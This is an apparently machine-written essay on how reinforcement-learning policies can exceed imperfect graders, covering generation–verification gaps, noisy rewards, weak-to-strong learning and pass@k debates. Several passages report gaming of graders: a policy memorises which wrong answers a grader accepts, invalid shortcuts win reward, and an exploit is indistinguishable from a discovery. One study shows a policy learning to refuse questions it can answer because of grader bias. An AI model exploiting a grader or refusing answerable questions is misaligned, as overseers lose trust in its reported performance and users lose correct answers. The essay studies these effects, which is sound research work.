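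Steps 1 to 3 concern improvements that the grader can't detect, and they mostly hold. Step 1 needs some care, because the policy already knows a lot from earlier training and the scores can lead it to use that knowledge. Step 3 is about average scores, so it applies only to differences that leave the average unchanged. Suppose a judge accepts 71% of complete proofs and 69% of proofs with a small gap. One verdict gives almost no clue about whether a proof is complete. But after about 4,200 verdicts on each kind, the expected difference is twice its standard error, so a long enough training run can detect it.

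Even then, the policy may improve by accident. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, policies trained with a grader that accepted near misses still learned to get more sums exactly right, until nearly every answer was close enough to pass.

Step 4 is about what the grader could produce, and step 5 is about how often its verdicts are right. Neither step follows from information theory, and both are false in general.

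### How much easier judging is than producing

Step 4 fails whenever judging is easier than producing. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a way to measure the difference. Let $R(f)$ be the average true reward of a policy $f$, and let $f_g$ be the same policy after a grader $g$ has reweighted its outputs, for example by discarding every output that it rejects. The generation–verification gap is then

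$$\text{gap}(f,g) = R(f_g) - R(f).$$

For a pass-or-fail grader, the gap has a simple link to Youden's index $J$. If a share $c$ of the policy's attempts at a problem are right and the grader accepts a share $q$ of all attempts, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{c(1-c)J}{q}.$$

The earlier grader accepts 90% of right proofs and 20% of wrong ones. If the policy is right 10% of the time, one third of the accepted proofs are right, so the gap between their accuracy and the policy's is 23 percentage points. The calculation doesn't use the grader's own ability to write proofs, and the gap is positive whenever $J$ is positive.

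(The term has other uses. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, apply it to the share of problems where the policy produces a right answer but the verifier fails to pick it. In that sense a large gap is bad news about the verifier.)

Song and colleagues had models sample 128 answers to each question and judge every one. The table shows the results for three Qwen-2 models that judged their own answers to trivia questions and small Sudoku puzzles. Gaps are in percentage points.

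| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't tell whether its guess is right, so self-checking barely helps with trivia. Even a task that is easy to check in principle can be too hard for a particular grader to check. Sudoku puzzles are easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models gained from checking their own solutions. On maths problems, almost no method of self-checking helped the smallest models, while medium-sized and large models gained if they reasoned before giving a verdict.

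Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models can sometimes recognise facts they can't recall. They fine-tuned eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge a proposed answer before they could supply it, and the gap usually closed with more training. This is compatible with the trivia results, because Davidson and colleagues mostly gave the model an answer to judge, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own guesses. Recognising the right answer is little use in training if the policy never guesses it. After further training replaced a fact with a new one, models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one, so recognition can also be out of date.

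The gap also depends on which model does the grading. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) estimated it for 37 models on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. It was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from a different family of models. Mathematical and logical tasks benefited most. Stronger problem solvers gained no more from self-checking than weaker ones, and they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Newer reasoning models may have less to gain because they already check their work as they go. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their outputs, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

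*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a related bias. It measured the similarity of two models by how often they give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. All nine judges tested gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate.

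A larger grader helps, but a larger policy is harder to grade. Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. Having a small model check a larger one didn't always help. Grading could also get harder within a single training run as the policy improves.

Small models can still be decent judges of difficult work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on Olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Each model's score was the average of the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of wrong proofs it rejected. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 76.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.7%, or a $J$ of about 0.53 and 0.75. The small models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs.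 Calling the Qwen model 12 times with eight different prompts, and requiring at least eight approvals, raised its score on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%. The proofs in these tests were fixed in advance, so a policy trained against such a judge might find more of its weaknesses.

### The Jacobian counterexample

A result from July 2026 shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it. The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps that use polynomials to send points to points. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has an inverse, so two different points never land in the same place.

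Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a casual social media post, as Monash Lens reported in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. He had found it using the company's model Claude Fable. In three variables, the map is

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}.$$

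The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by computing one determinant and substituting three points.

The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" on his blog, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Finding the map was harder. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which had to vanish, and a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to succeed. But a proof checker can confirm such a map without being able to search for one. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives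 a machine-checked proof dated 20 July, the day of the announcement.

The example settles step 4 for exact checkers, though it doesn't show how training taught the model to find the map. In a sense, any grader could also produce whatever it can recognise. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that a verifier becomes a generator if someone proposes candidates and tests each one. The difference is the amount of search needed, which reinforcement learning can reduce by teaching the policy to propose better candidates. With an approximate judge, the same procedure raises the expected quality of the answer but can't guarantee that it's right.

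### Why reinforcement learning helps when the verifier is simple

If a reward model can only lose information from its training data, it seems odd to train one instead of training the policy directly on the preference data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that the two approaches give equally good policies under idealised conditions, one of which is that the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions.

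In practice they don't. The paper compared them on a summarisation task with two small Pythia models. One approach trained the policy directly on human preferences with DPO. The other trained a reward model on the same data, starting from the same checkpoint, then sampled 25 summaries per prompt and applied DPO to the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. GPT-4o judged the results against summaries written by people.

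| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Directly on the preferences | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Through a reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |

The smaller model reached only 52.2% when trained directly for twice as long. Reward variance can't explain the difference either, because DPO uses only which summary ranked higher, not the size of the scores.

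According to the paper, the best-supported explanation is that a rule for judging answers can be much simpler than a procedure for producing them. A learner could pick up the rules of Sudoku from a modest number of good and bad grids, but would need far more examples to learn a method for solving the puzzles. Once the learner has the rules, reinforcement learning can search for a method. This search also covers a smaller space than direct training does, because it considers only policies that do well by some simple rule rather than every policy that might fit the data.

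This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the reward model makes the information in the preference data easier to use without adding to it. The evidence is weaker than the theory, since the win rates come from another language model's judgments, and people might judge the summaries differently.

### How random errors average out

Step 5 fails because training combines many verdicts. Suppose a grader's verdicts are correct 70% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to anything the policy can see. On every problem, a correct proof then earns an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one earns 0.3. The policy that earns the most reward from this grader therefore gives a correct proof every time it can, even though 30% of the verdicts it learned from were wrong.

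The effect is the same as taking a majority vote. If the grader judged one proof several times and its errors were independent, the majority verdict would be right 84% of the time with five verdicts, 92% with 11 and 98% with 25.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulated picking the best of $N$ candidates using a verifier whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. With 4,096 candidates, the gain was 50.2% of what a perfect verifier would have achieved. In that model the gain keeps growing with the number of candidates, so the weak verifier makes the search less efficient but does not put a ceiling on the gain.

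Many graders give the same answer the same verdict every time, so grading it repeatedly doesn't average out their errors. The policy can then learn a wrong answer to a particular question. Whether the error spreads to other questions matters more, and Yue and Vance (2026) tested this in 814 training runs in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions, with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

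One of their graders accepted a fixed but arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, selected by a hash of the question and answer. After the policy was trained, the grader accepted 83–85% of its wrong answers to the training questions, so the policy had memorised which wrong answers the grader would accept. On new questions, the grader accepted 35–36% of its wrong answers, no more than chance, because the accepted answers had no common pattern for the policy to learn.

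The right answers in the graders' keys didn't carry over much to new questions either, where training corrected only about one answer in a hundred. Training mostly taught the policies to act on their own uncertainty, which they could learn from a grader with no answer key. Yue and Vance built such a grader by sampling 32 answers from the untrained policy and accepting the most common one if it appeared at least 20 times. On average, the resulting policies scored within 0.2 points of those trained with an answer key, on a scale of 0 to 100.

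This may be specific to factual recall, where there is little to work out and, as Song and colleagues found, little gap to exploit. A strong KL penalty also kept the policies close to their starting point. Better graders still helped somewhat, as training with a much stronger model as the judge scored 2.0 points higher than training with the policy's own vote.

### When the policy copies the grader's errors

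Averaging doesn't help if the grader's errors fall on a kind of case that the policy can recognise. Yue and Vance's training set contained 12 questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama could already answer. A strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known. It still answered nearly all the questions about present-day states.

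To confirm the cause, the researchers copied another judge's verdicts and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Llama refused to answer 31% of the questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, 85% when it rejected four of them, and 97% when it rejected all 12.

Llama also refused to answer more often than its judges rejected right answers. Strict judges accepted between 13% and 45% of the right answers about the capitals of former states, but Llama refused to name 89–98% of those capitals. The rewards help to explain this. "I don't know" always earns 0.5, so answering earns more on average only if the judge accepts that kind of answer more than half the time. Always refusing therefore earns the most whether the judge accepts 45% of these answers or 5%. Averaging removes the variation in the judge's verdicts but leaves its bias, and the policy learns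 to refuse almost always.

Llama retained the knowledge. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem, because a policy trained with random rejections of the same strictness refused about as many questions in total.

Adding more judges helps only if their errors differ. A majority vote of five judges removed 85% of the category for one policy and 95% for the other, because the judges had the same doubt. By contrast, Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined many reward models and judges to choose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B, giving more weight to the ones they estimated to be more reliable. This raised Llama's average accuracy to 87.7%, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini. Their method assumes that the graders err independently among right answers and among wrong answers. Goel and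 colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which makes that assumption harder to meet.

### Strong students with weak supervisors

The largest body of evidence on learners that outdo their teachers comes from *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one. Burns and colleagues introduced the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They found that strong models fine-tuned on labels from weaker models could outperform those weaker models, but did worse than strong models trained on correct labels.

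One reason is that the student and the supervisor know different things. Across 180 training runs with 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where their answers differed more from the supervisor's. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. According to the same paper, a student that trains for too long will start to fit the supervisor's errors.

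*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how useful it is. Suppose the truth is a straight line, and the student can only fit straight lines. One supervisor's labels zigzag widely above and below the truth. Another's are closer to the truth but drift steadily upwards from it. A student trained on the first set of labels can't reproduce the zigzag, so it fits a line through the middle and ends up nearly right. If it trains on the second set instead, it fits the drift and copies the supervisor's error in full, even though those labels are more accurate.

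In the simplest version of their theory, the mean squared errors are

$$\text{supervisor} = E_{\text{copied}} + E_{\text{filtered}}, \qquad \text{student} = A + E_{\text{copied}}.$$

$E_{\text{copied}}$ comes from the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent, and $E_{\text{filtered}}$ from the part that it can't. $A$ is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student therefore beats the supervisor if $E_{\text{filtered}}$ is larger than $A$. In one example, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two different cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. (An $A$ of 2 and a supervisor error made up of 4 and 1 would give these numbers.)

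Unlabelled data can't always show whether learning from a supervisor will help or do harm. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical without correct labels, yet learning from the same supervisor helps in one and does harm in the other. A limited number of correct labels can distinguish them. The theory covers linear learners. A large neural network can represent many more kinds of error, so it may filter out less of the supervisor's error.

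Another approach is to discard the labels most likely to be wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activity whether the model's answer was right, then kept only the answers the network rated most likely to be right. On general-knowledge questions, a weak model with 52.6% accuracy raised a 14-billion-parameter student from 79.4% to 87.1%, compared with 87.0% for training on correct labels. Training the network requires correct labels, but they can come from a different dataset.

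Their maths experiments used GRPO. A supervisor that solved only 4.3% of the test problems helped to raise an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student from 18.9% to 26.6%, while using correct answers instead raised it to 27.4%. Selecting the supervisor's answers without the trust scores still gave 26.0%. When the reward depends on matching the supervisor's answer, a wrong answer does little damage if the student never gives it, because every attempt fails and the group produces no update. Some of the gain may not depend on the supervisor, since Qwen models have improved on maths even with random rewards.

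A weak model can also comment on answers instead of labelling them. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter model criticise the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model, which then revised them. On 60 competition problems, the larger model's accuracy rose from 71.67% to 75.00%, a gain of two problems, although the critic alone scored only 40.00%.

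The comparison also has no condition in which the strong model revises without a critique. Results from another pair of models on a test of following instructions suggest that revision alone may account for much of the gain. That pair's strong model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts on 77.8% of tasks without revision, 90.8% with the weak model's critiques, and 88.0% with critiques the researchers had picked for being unhelpful. On a set of science questions, however, it did slightly worse with unhelpful critiques than without revision. When Jin and colleagues later trained the strong model, they kept only critiques that led to a correct answer, so the method still needed an answer key or some other check.

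### What carries over from labels to rewards

Most of this work doesn't train a policy on a grader's scores.

| Work | What the stronger model learns from | Reinforcement learning on rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | A weak model's labels | No |
| Goel and colleagues | A weak model's labels | No |
| Li and Cai | Weak labels, in theory for linear learners | No |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, general knowledge and chess | A weak model's most trusted labels | No |
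| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, maths | A weak model's most trusted answers | Yes, with GRPO |
| Jin and colleagues | Its own behavior when given a useful critique | No |

In general, a learner can ignore errors unless they follow a pattern it can represent, in which case it copies them. This also holds for rewards, where Yue and Vance observed both effects. The multiplication experiments by Li, Pandey and Chen support this, since training mostly removed mistakes specific to one problem and kept more of those that many problems shared.

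Results from training a student on labels may not fully apply to reinforcement learning. A label can give the student an answer it would never have produced, whereas a reward can only favor some of the policy's own attempts over others. This protects the policy from learning wrong answers it never gives, but it also means the grader can't supply a right answer that the policy hasn't found.

The other difference makes rewards riskier. A weak supervisor usually labels a fixed set of examples, so an error that affects 1% of them still affects 1% at the end of training. But if a grader wrongly rewards 1% of the policy's early attempts, the policy learns to produce more attempts like those, and the error can affect most of its later attempts.

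Weak-to-strong methods can also train the grader itself. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a weak reward model labels pairs of answers, and a stronger reward model learns from those labels. As the title indicates, the stronger model's gains on familiar preferences may not extend to different ones. This matters for training a policy because the policy's answers can move away from the kind the reward model learned to compare.

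## Valid solutions the grader never anticipated

A grader scores attempts but can't supply right answers, so anything new has to come from the policy. One argument is that the policy can outdo its grader by learning from solutions the grader accepted, then interpolating between them to produce a valid one that the grader's makers hadn't anticipated.

Shared weights make this likely. An update on attempt $y$, with advantage $A$ and learning rate $\eta$, also changes the probability of every other attempt $y'$, by roughly

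$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y') \approx \eta A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y').$$

The product of the two gradients is large when both attempts depend on the weights in similar ways. If two accepted proofs each share some steps with a third, rewarding them makes the third more likely, even if the policy has never written it. The effect is the same for an invalid proof with those steps. Once the policy starts writing the third proof, the grader's verdict determines whether training makes it more common or eliminates it.

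### A line from 0 to 10

Suppose every solution is a number from 0 to 10. The grader has examples of two good solutions, 3 and 7, and two bad ones, 0 and 10. Training has rewarded the policy for the good ones and penalized it for the bad ones. Suppose each update also affects other numbers, with the effect at distance $d$ scaled by $e^{-d^2/8}$.

Updating each of the four numbers once, by the same amount, then raises the log-probability of 5 by 1.13 and that of 3 by 0.81 (before rescaling the probabilities to add up to one). The policy starts producing 5 even though 5 has never earned a reward. If the influence faded twice as quickly with distance, 5 would gain only 0.27.

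A smooth curve through the grader's four examples is

$$s(x) = \frac{x(10-x)}{21}.$$

The grader gives 0 at both ends, 1 at 3 and 7, and 1.19 at 5, so the untested solution scores higher than the two known to be good. A stricter grader might give 1 to numbers within 0.5 of a known good solution and 0 to everything else. Suppose the policy's next eight attempts are three 3s, three 7s, one 5 and one 0.

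| What is really valid | Grader | Score of 5 | Advantage of 5 | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from 2 to 8 | Smooth | 1.19 | +0.84 | A new valid solution spreads |
| Only 2 to 4 and 6 to 8 | Smooth | 1.19 | +0.84 | An exploit spreads |
| Everything from 2 to 8 | Near matches only | 0 | −1.73 | The policy unlearns a valid solution |

The first two rows contain the same scores and produce the same update, so a discovery and an exploit can be indistinguishable to the grader. Telling them apart takes evidence from outside its four examples. The strict grader blocks the exploit only by also blocking every discovery more than 0.5 away from a known solution. A checker that applied the real rule exactly would get both cases right.

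The toy case probably makes interpolation look better than it is. On a line, most points between two good solutions may well be good, but joining half of one proof to half of another usually doesn't produce a proof.

### Telling discoveries from exploits

Counting discoveries and exploits separately requires a second grader that makes no mistakes. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task with such a grader in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, one rule at a time, then trained it with GRPO to reduce a long string to a single letter. The reward depended only on the output format and the final letter.

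On the harder problems, the rule-by-rule solution didn't fit in the 256 tokens allowed, so the policy needed shortcuts. Some shortcuts are valid. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", then turning "bae" straight into "a" merges two legal steps. Other shortcuts match no sequence of legal steps. The grader didn't check steps, so it would reward either kind if the final letter was right.

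The policy found both valid and invalid shortcuts and came to rely mostly on valid ones. Merged steps overtook single steps after about 12,500 iterations, and invalid shortcuts stayed rare. A second method, rejection fine-tuning, trains the model to copy only successful attempts. It also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid.

Abdulsalam and colleagues trace the difference to the failed attempts. Suppose $n$ of $G$ attempts succeed, and a certain shortcut appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. The GRPO update on that shortcut is then proportional to

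$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

If four of eight attempts succeed and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and three failures, its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and the shortcut becomes less likely. A grader that checks only final answers can therefore weed out invalid steps if they usually lead to wrong answers, but an invalid step that always led to the right letter would be rewarded as much as a valid one. Rejection fine-tuning, by contrast, trains only on the successes, so it copies the shortcut from the one success that contains it, along with everything else.

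### How different graders treat the unforeseen

The kind of grader affects which surprises it accepts. The rejection rates below come from studies reviewed by Gupta and Joshi.

| Grader | Treatment of an unforeseen valid solution | Measured rejection of valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | Accepts it if it is in the formal language | None for valid formal proofs, by design |
| Reference answer | Accepts a new method, but may reject a new way of writing the result | 7–14% in maths, 42–65% in general science |
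| Rubric | Gives credit only for the features its author listed | 4–7% of criteria that answers met, for a weak judge |
| Learned score | Depends on how much it resembles good training examples | 39.2% for one maths reward model |

An exact checker handles unanticipated solutions best, as with the Jacobian counterexample. But it also accepts solutions that exploit a badly written problem. An audit of five sets of formal problems reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them confirmed by machine. The findings included statements that were true for trivial reasons and others that nobody could prove.

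Checkers that compare answers with a reference rarely accept wrong answers, but they often reject right ones. Of 226,000 answers that one such checker rejected, 38.5% were right. Most of these differed from the reference in language, formatting or notation, so they were mostly unexpected ways of writing an answer rather than new ideas. Correcting these rejections still raised a trained policy's score from 51.82 to 54.46. Zhu and Kang collected a model's supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4% were right, because the answer key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

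A test suite should accept any program that behaves correctly, but tests that are too narrow can reject some that do. Gupta and Joshi report that in one audit, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

The low figure for rubrics is misleading because it measures only how often a judge wrongly fails an answer on a listed criterion, as determined by a panel of stronger models. A judge could get every criterion right and still give a low score to a good answer that the rubric's author hadn't imagined. Gupta and Joshi give no rate for that error.

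Learned graders can be least accurate on hard problems, where new solutions matter most. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. Other learned graders are too lenient, so learned graders as a group are not consistently too strict or too lenient.

A grader can suppress a new method even if it sometimes accepts it. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of correct answers that use the usual method but only 50% of those that use a new one, and the policy's average reward is 0.8. The new method then earns less than average, so GRPO makes it less likely. As with planted false negatives, the policy may find a form that the grader accepts, but this helps the new method only if it can be written in that form.

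### What the policy never samples

Even a perfect grader can only reward solutions that the policy writes. Rad and colleagues show how strict this limit is in a simplified model, where each kind of solution to a problem has its own adjustable number. If a share $c$ of attempts is right and the grader makes no errors, then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \eta\,[c(1-c)]^{3/2}.$$

If $c$ starts at zero, it stays there. With very large groups, reaching a success rate of one half takes about ten times as long starting from 0.01% as from 1%. In groups of eight, a lone success can't get an advantage above 2.65, so reaching one half takes closer to a hundred times as long.

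The starting probabilities also decide which right solution wins. If $y_i$ is the share of right attempts that use method $i$, then in the same model

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} \;\propto\; y_i\Big(y_i - \sum_j y_j^2\Big).$$

Suppose 60% of correct proofs use induction and 40% use contradiction. The squares of these shares sum to 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Induction's share is above this sum and grows, while contradiction's is below it and shrinks, although the grader gives both full marks. The more common method gets more of the updates, so its lead keeps growing. A valid new method can disappear even though the grader accepts it every time, because an older method was more common at the start.

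A language model is less rigid than the simplified model. It gives every text a nonzero probability, so the practical limit is what it is likely to sample in training. It also uses the same weights for every problem, so rewards on easier problems can make it likely enough to sample a solution to a harder one. The simplified model leaves this out because it treats each problem separately.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

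Language models can find solutions that people had missed, as the Jacobian counterexample shows. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

The case for the second view relies largely on pass@$k$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. For a problem the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt, this is $1-(1-p)^k$. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems at $k = 128$ before training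 than after.

Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average success on one attempt rises from 26% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only one. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training helps when the model's most common answer is right and does harm when the model gives the right answer only rarely.

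Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 grade-school problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The original model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though that test used only two competition problems.

More recent work has found similar patterns. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The model from before training solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes what a model outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

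One reply is that a policy can make real gains even as its pass@$k$ falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that if a problem's success rate is one in eight, its pass@256 is almost 1. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256 but can make the policy's answers less varied. In their run, most of the damage came late. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

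They also found that some problems with no success in 256 attempts became solvable during training, although more problems went the other way. Chance accounts for some of this movement, since 256 failures don't prove that a model can never solve a problem. Their second test is stronger. When they updated the policy only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's. (GRPO would learn nothing from such groups, but a method that scores each failure −1 without subtracting the group's average can still steer the policy away from what it has tried.)

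*Ring-Zero* (2026) found some support for both sides in a trillion-parameter model. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing.

The letter-rewriting experiment gives clearer evidence of something new, because the researchers knew everything the model had learned from. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. The token limit strengthens this evidence, since the starting model knew the rules but didn't have enough tokens to apply them one by one.

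Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, and the model again learned valid shortcuts that it had rarely produced before reinforcement learning. In seven of nine circuits, it correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required, reducing "X or (Y xor Y)" to X. But the shortcuts depended on the model's earlier training. In the letter task, they never reliably appeared if that training had shown reductions mostly one at a time instead of in chains.

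Other experiments disagree about how readily a policy combines skills:

- *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on separate maths skills. They improved at each skill but mostly couldn't combine them, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that a policy could learn to solve chains of three to five subproblems if it had first seen worked examples with two. Without those examples it didn't improve, even though it could solve the subproblems. The paper notes a conflict with Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who found that a model could learn to combine skills it already had.
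- *Composition-RL* (2026) put two-part problems into the reinforcement learning itself. Accuracy on three-part problems was 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 40.3% after training on ordinary problems.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. The policy learned to build expressions with structures it hadn't met in training, by reusing smaller parts.

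Together, these findings suggest that a policy extends combinations of skills more easily than it starts combining them. If so, much of the dispute is about whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new ability. Either way, the grader has to judge unfamiliar combinations.

Outside help can work when a policy can't take the first step alone. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the policy's limit. They trained the policy on these solutions before reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points from its starting level, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the new solutions came from the teacher, this is evidence of a way past the support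 limit more than of discovery by the policy.

A more informative grader can also help. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a policy had to produce a target text that it initially wrote about 0.5% of the time. Training with pass-or-fail rewards didn't work, but partial credit for similarity to the target raised the rate to nearly 50%. The paper presents this as a challenge to the view that training only selects among existing behaviors. The result is weak evidence against that view, because a model with a 0.5% success rate would already succeed at least once in 256 attempts about 72% of the time. The method also requires giving the grader the target text, so it can't be used for solutions that nobody has anticipated.

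### Combining and inventing

Models can outperform the people they learn from without any grader. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained small models to predict the next move in human chess games, with no information about which moves were good. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500.

They did so only at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model nearly always choose its most likely output. At the normal temperature, a perfect imitator plays like a randomly chosen player from its training data, so on average it can't beat the best of them. Choosing the most likely move works more like a majority vote, which cancels out the players' individual blunders just as training averages out a grader's random errors.

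The vote works only if the players make different mistakes. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did no better than they did, probably because stronger players' moves are more alike. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Every good move their models made could have come from the training games or from generalising to similar positions.

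*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to interpolation. The researchers divided facts about a fictional world among simulated experts, then asked a model questions that needed facts from two of them. For example, one expert might know which town a person was born in, and another might know which country that town is in. No single expert could answer these questions, but the model got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Writing out the intermediate step raised its accuracy to over 60%.

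These answers did combine what different experts knew, since they appeared nowhere in the training data. But the kind of reasoning wasn't new, because the training data included 80,000 two-step facts of the same form, each within one expert's knowledge. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. Even with the intermediate step written out, up to two fifths of the combined answers were wrong, so a policy that learned this way would still need a grader that could judge answers none of the policy's sources could have given.

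## Whether the grader must improve faster than the policy

As a policy learns to combine skills in new ways, its grader has to judge outputs unlike the ones it judged at the start. This is the main reason for thinking that the grader must improve faster than the policy. People can mean at least three things by that:

- The grader must be more capable than the policy.
- The grader must improve at a higher rate than the policy.
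- The grader must stay able to tell good from bad among the outputs that the policy currently produces.

One of these conditions can hold without the others. Suppose the grader's and the policy's capabilities could be measured on the same scale, and the grader starts ten points ahead. If the policy gains two points a week and the grader gains one, the grader stays ahead for ten weeks while improving half as fast. Even a grader that is well ahead may be unable to tell apart the proofs the policy is currently writing.

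### Whether the grader must be more capable

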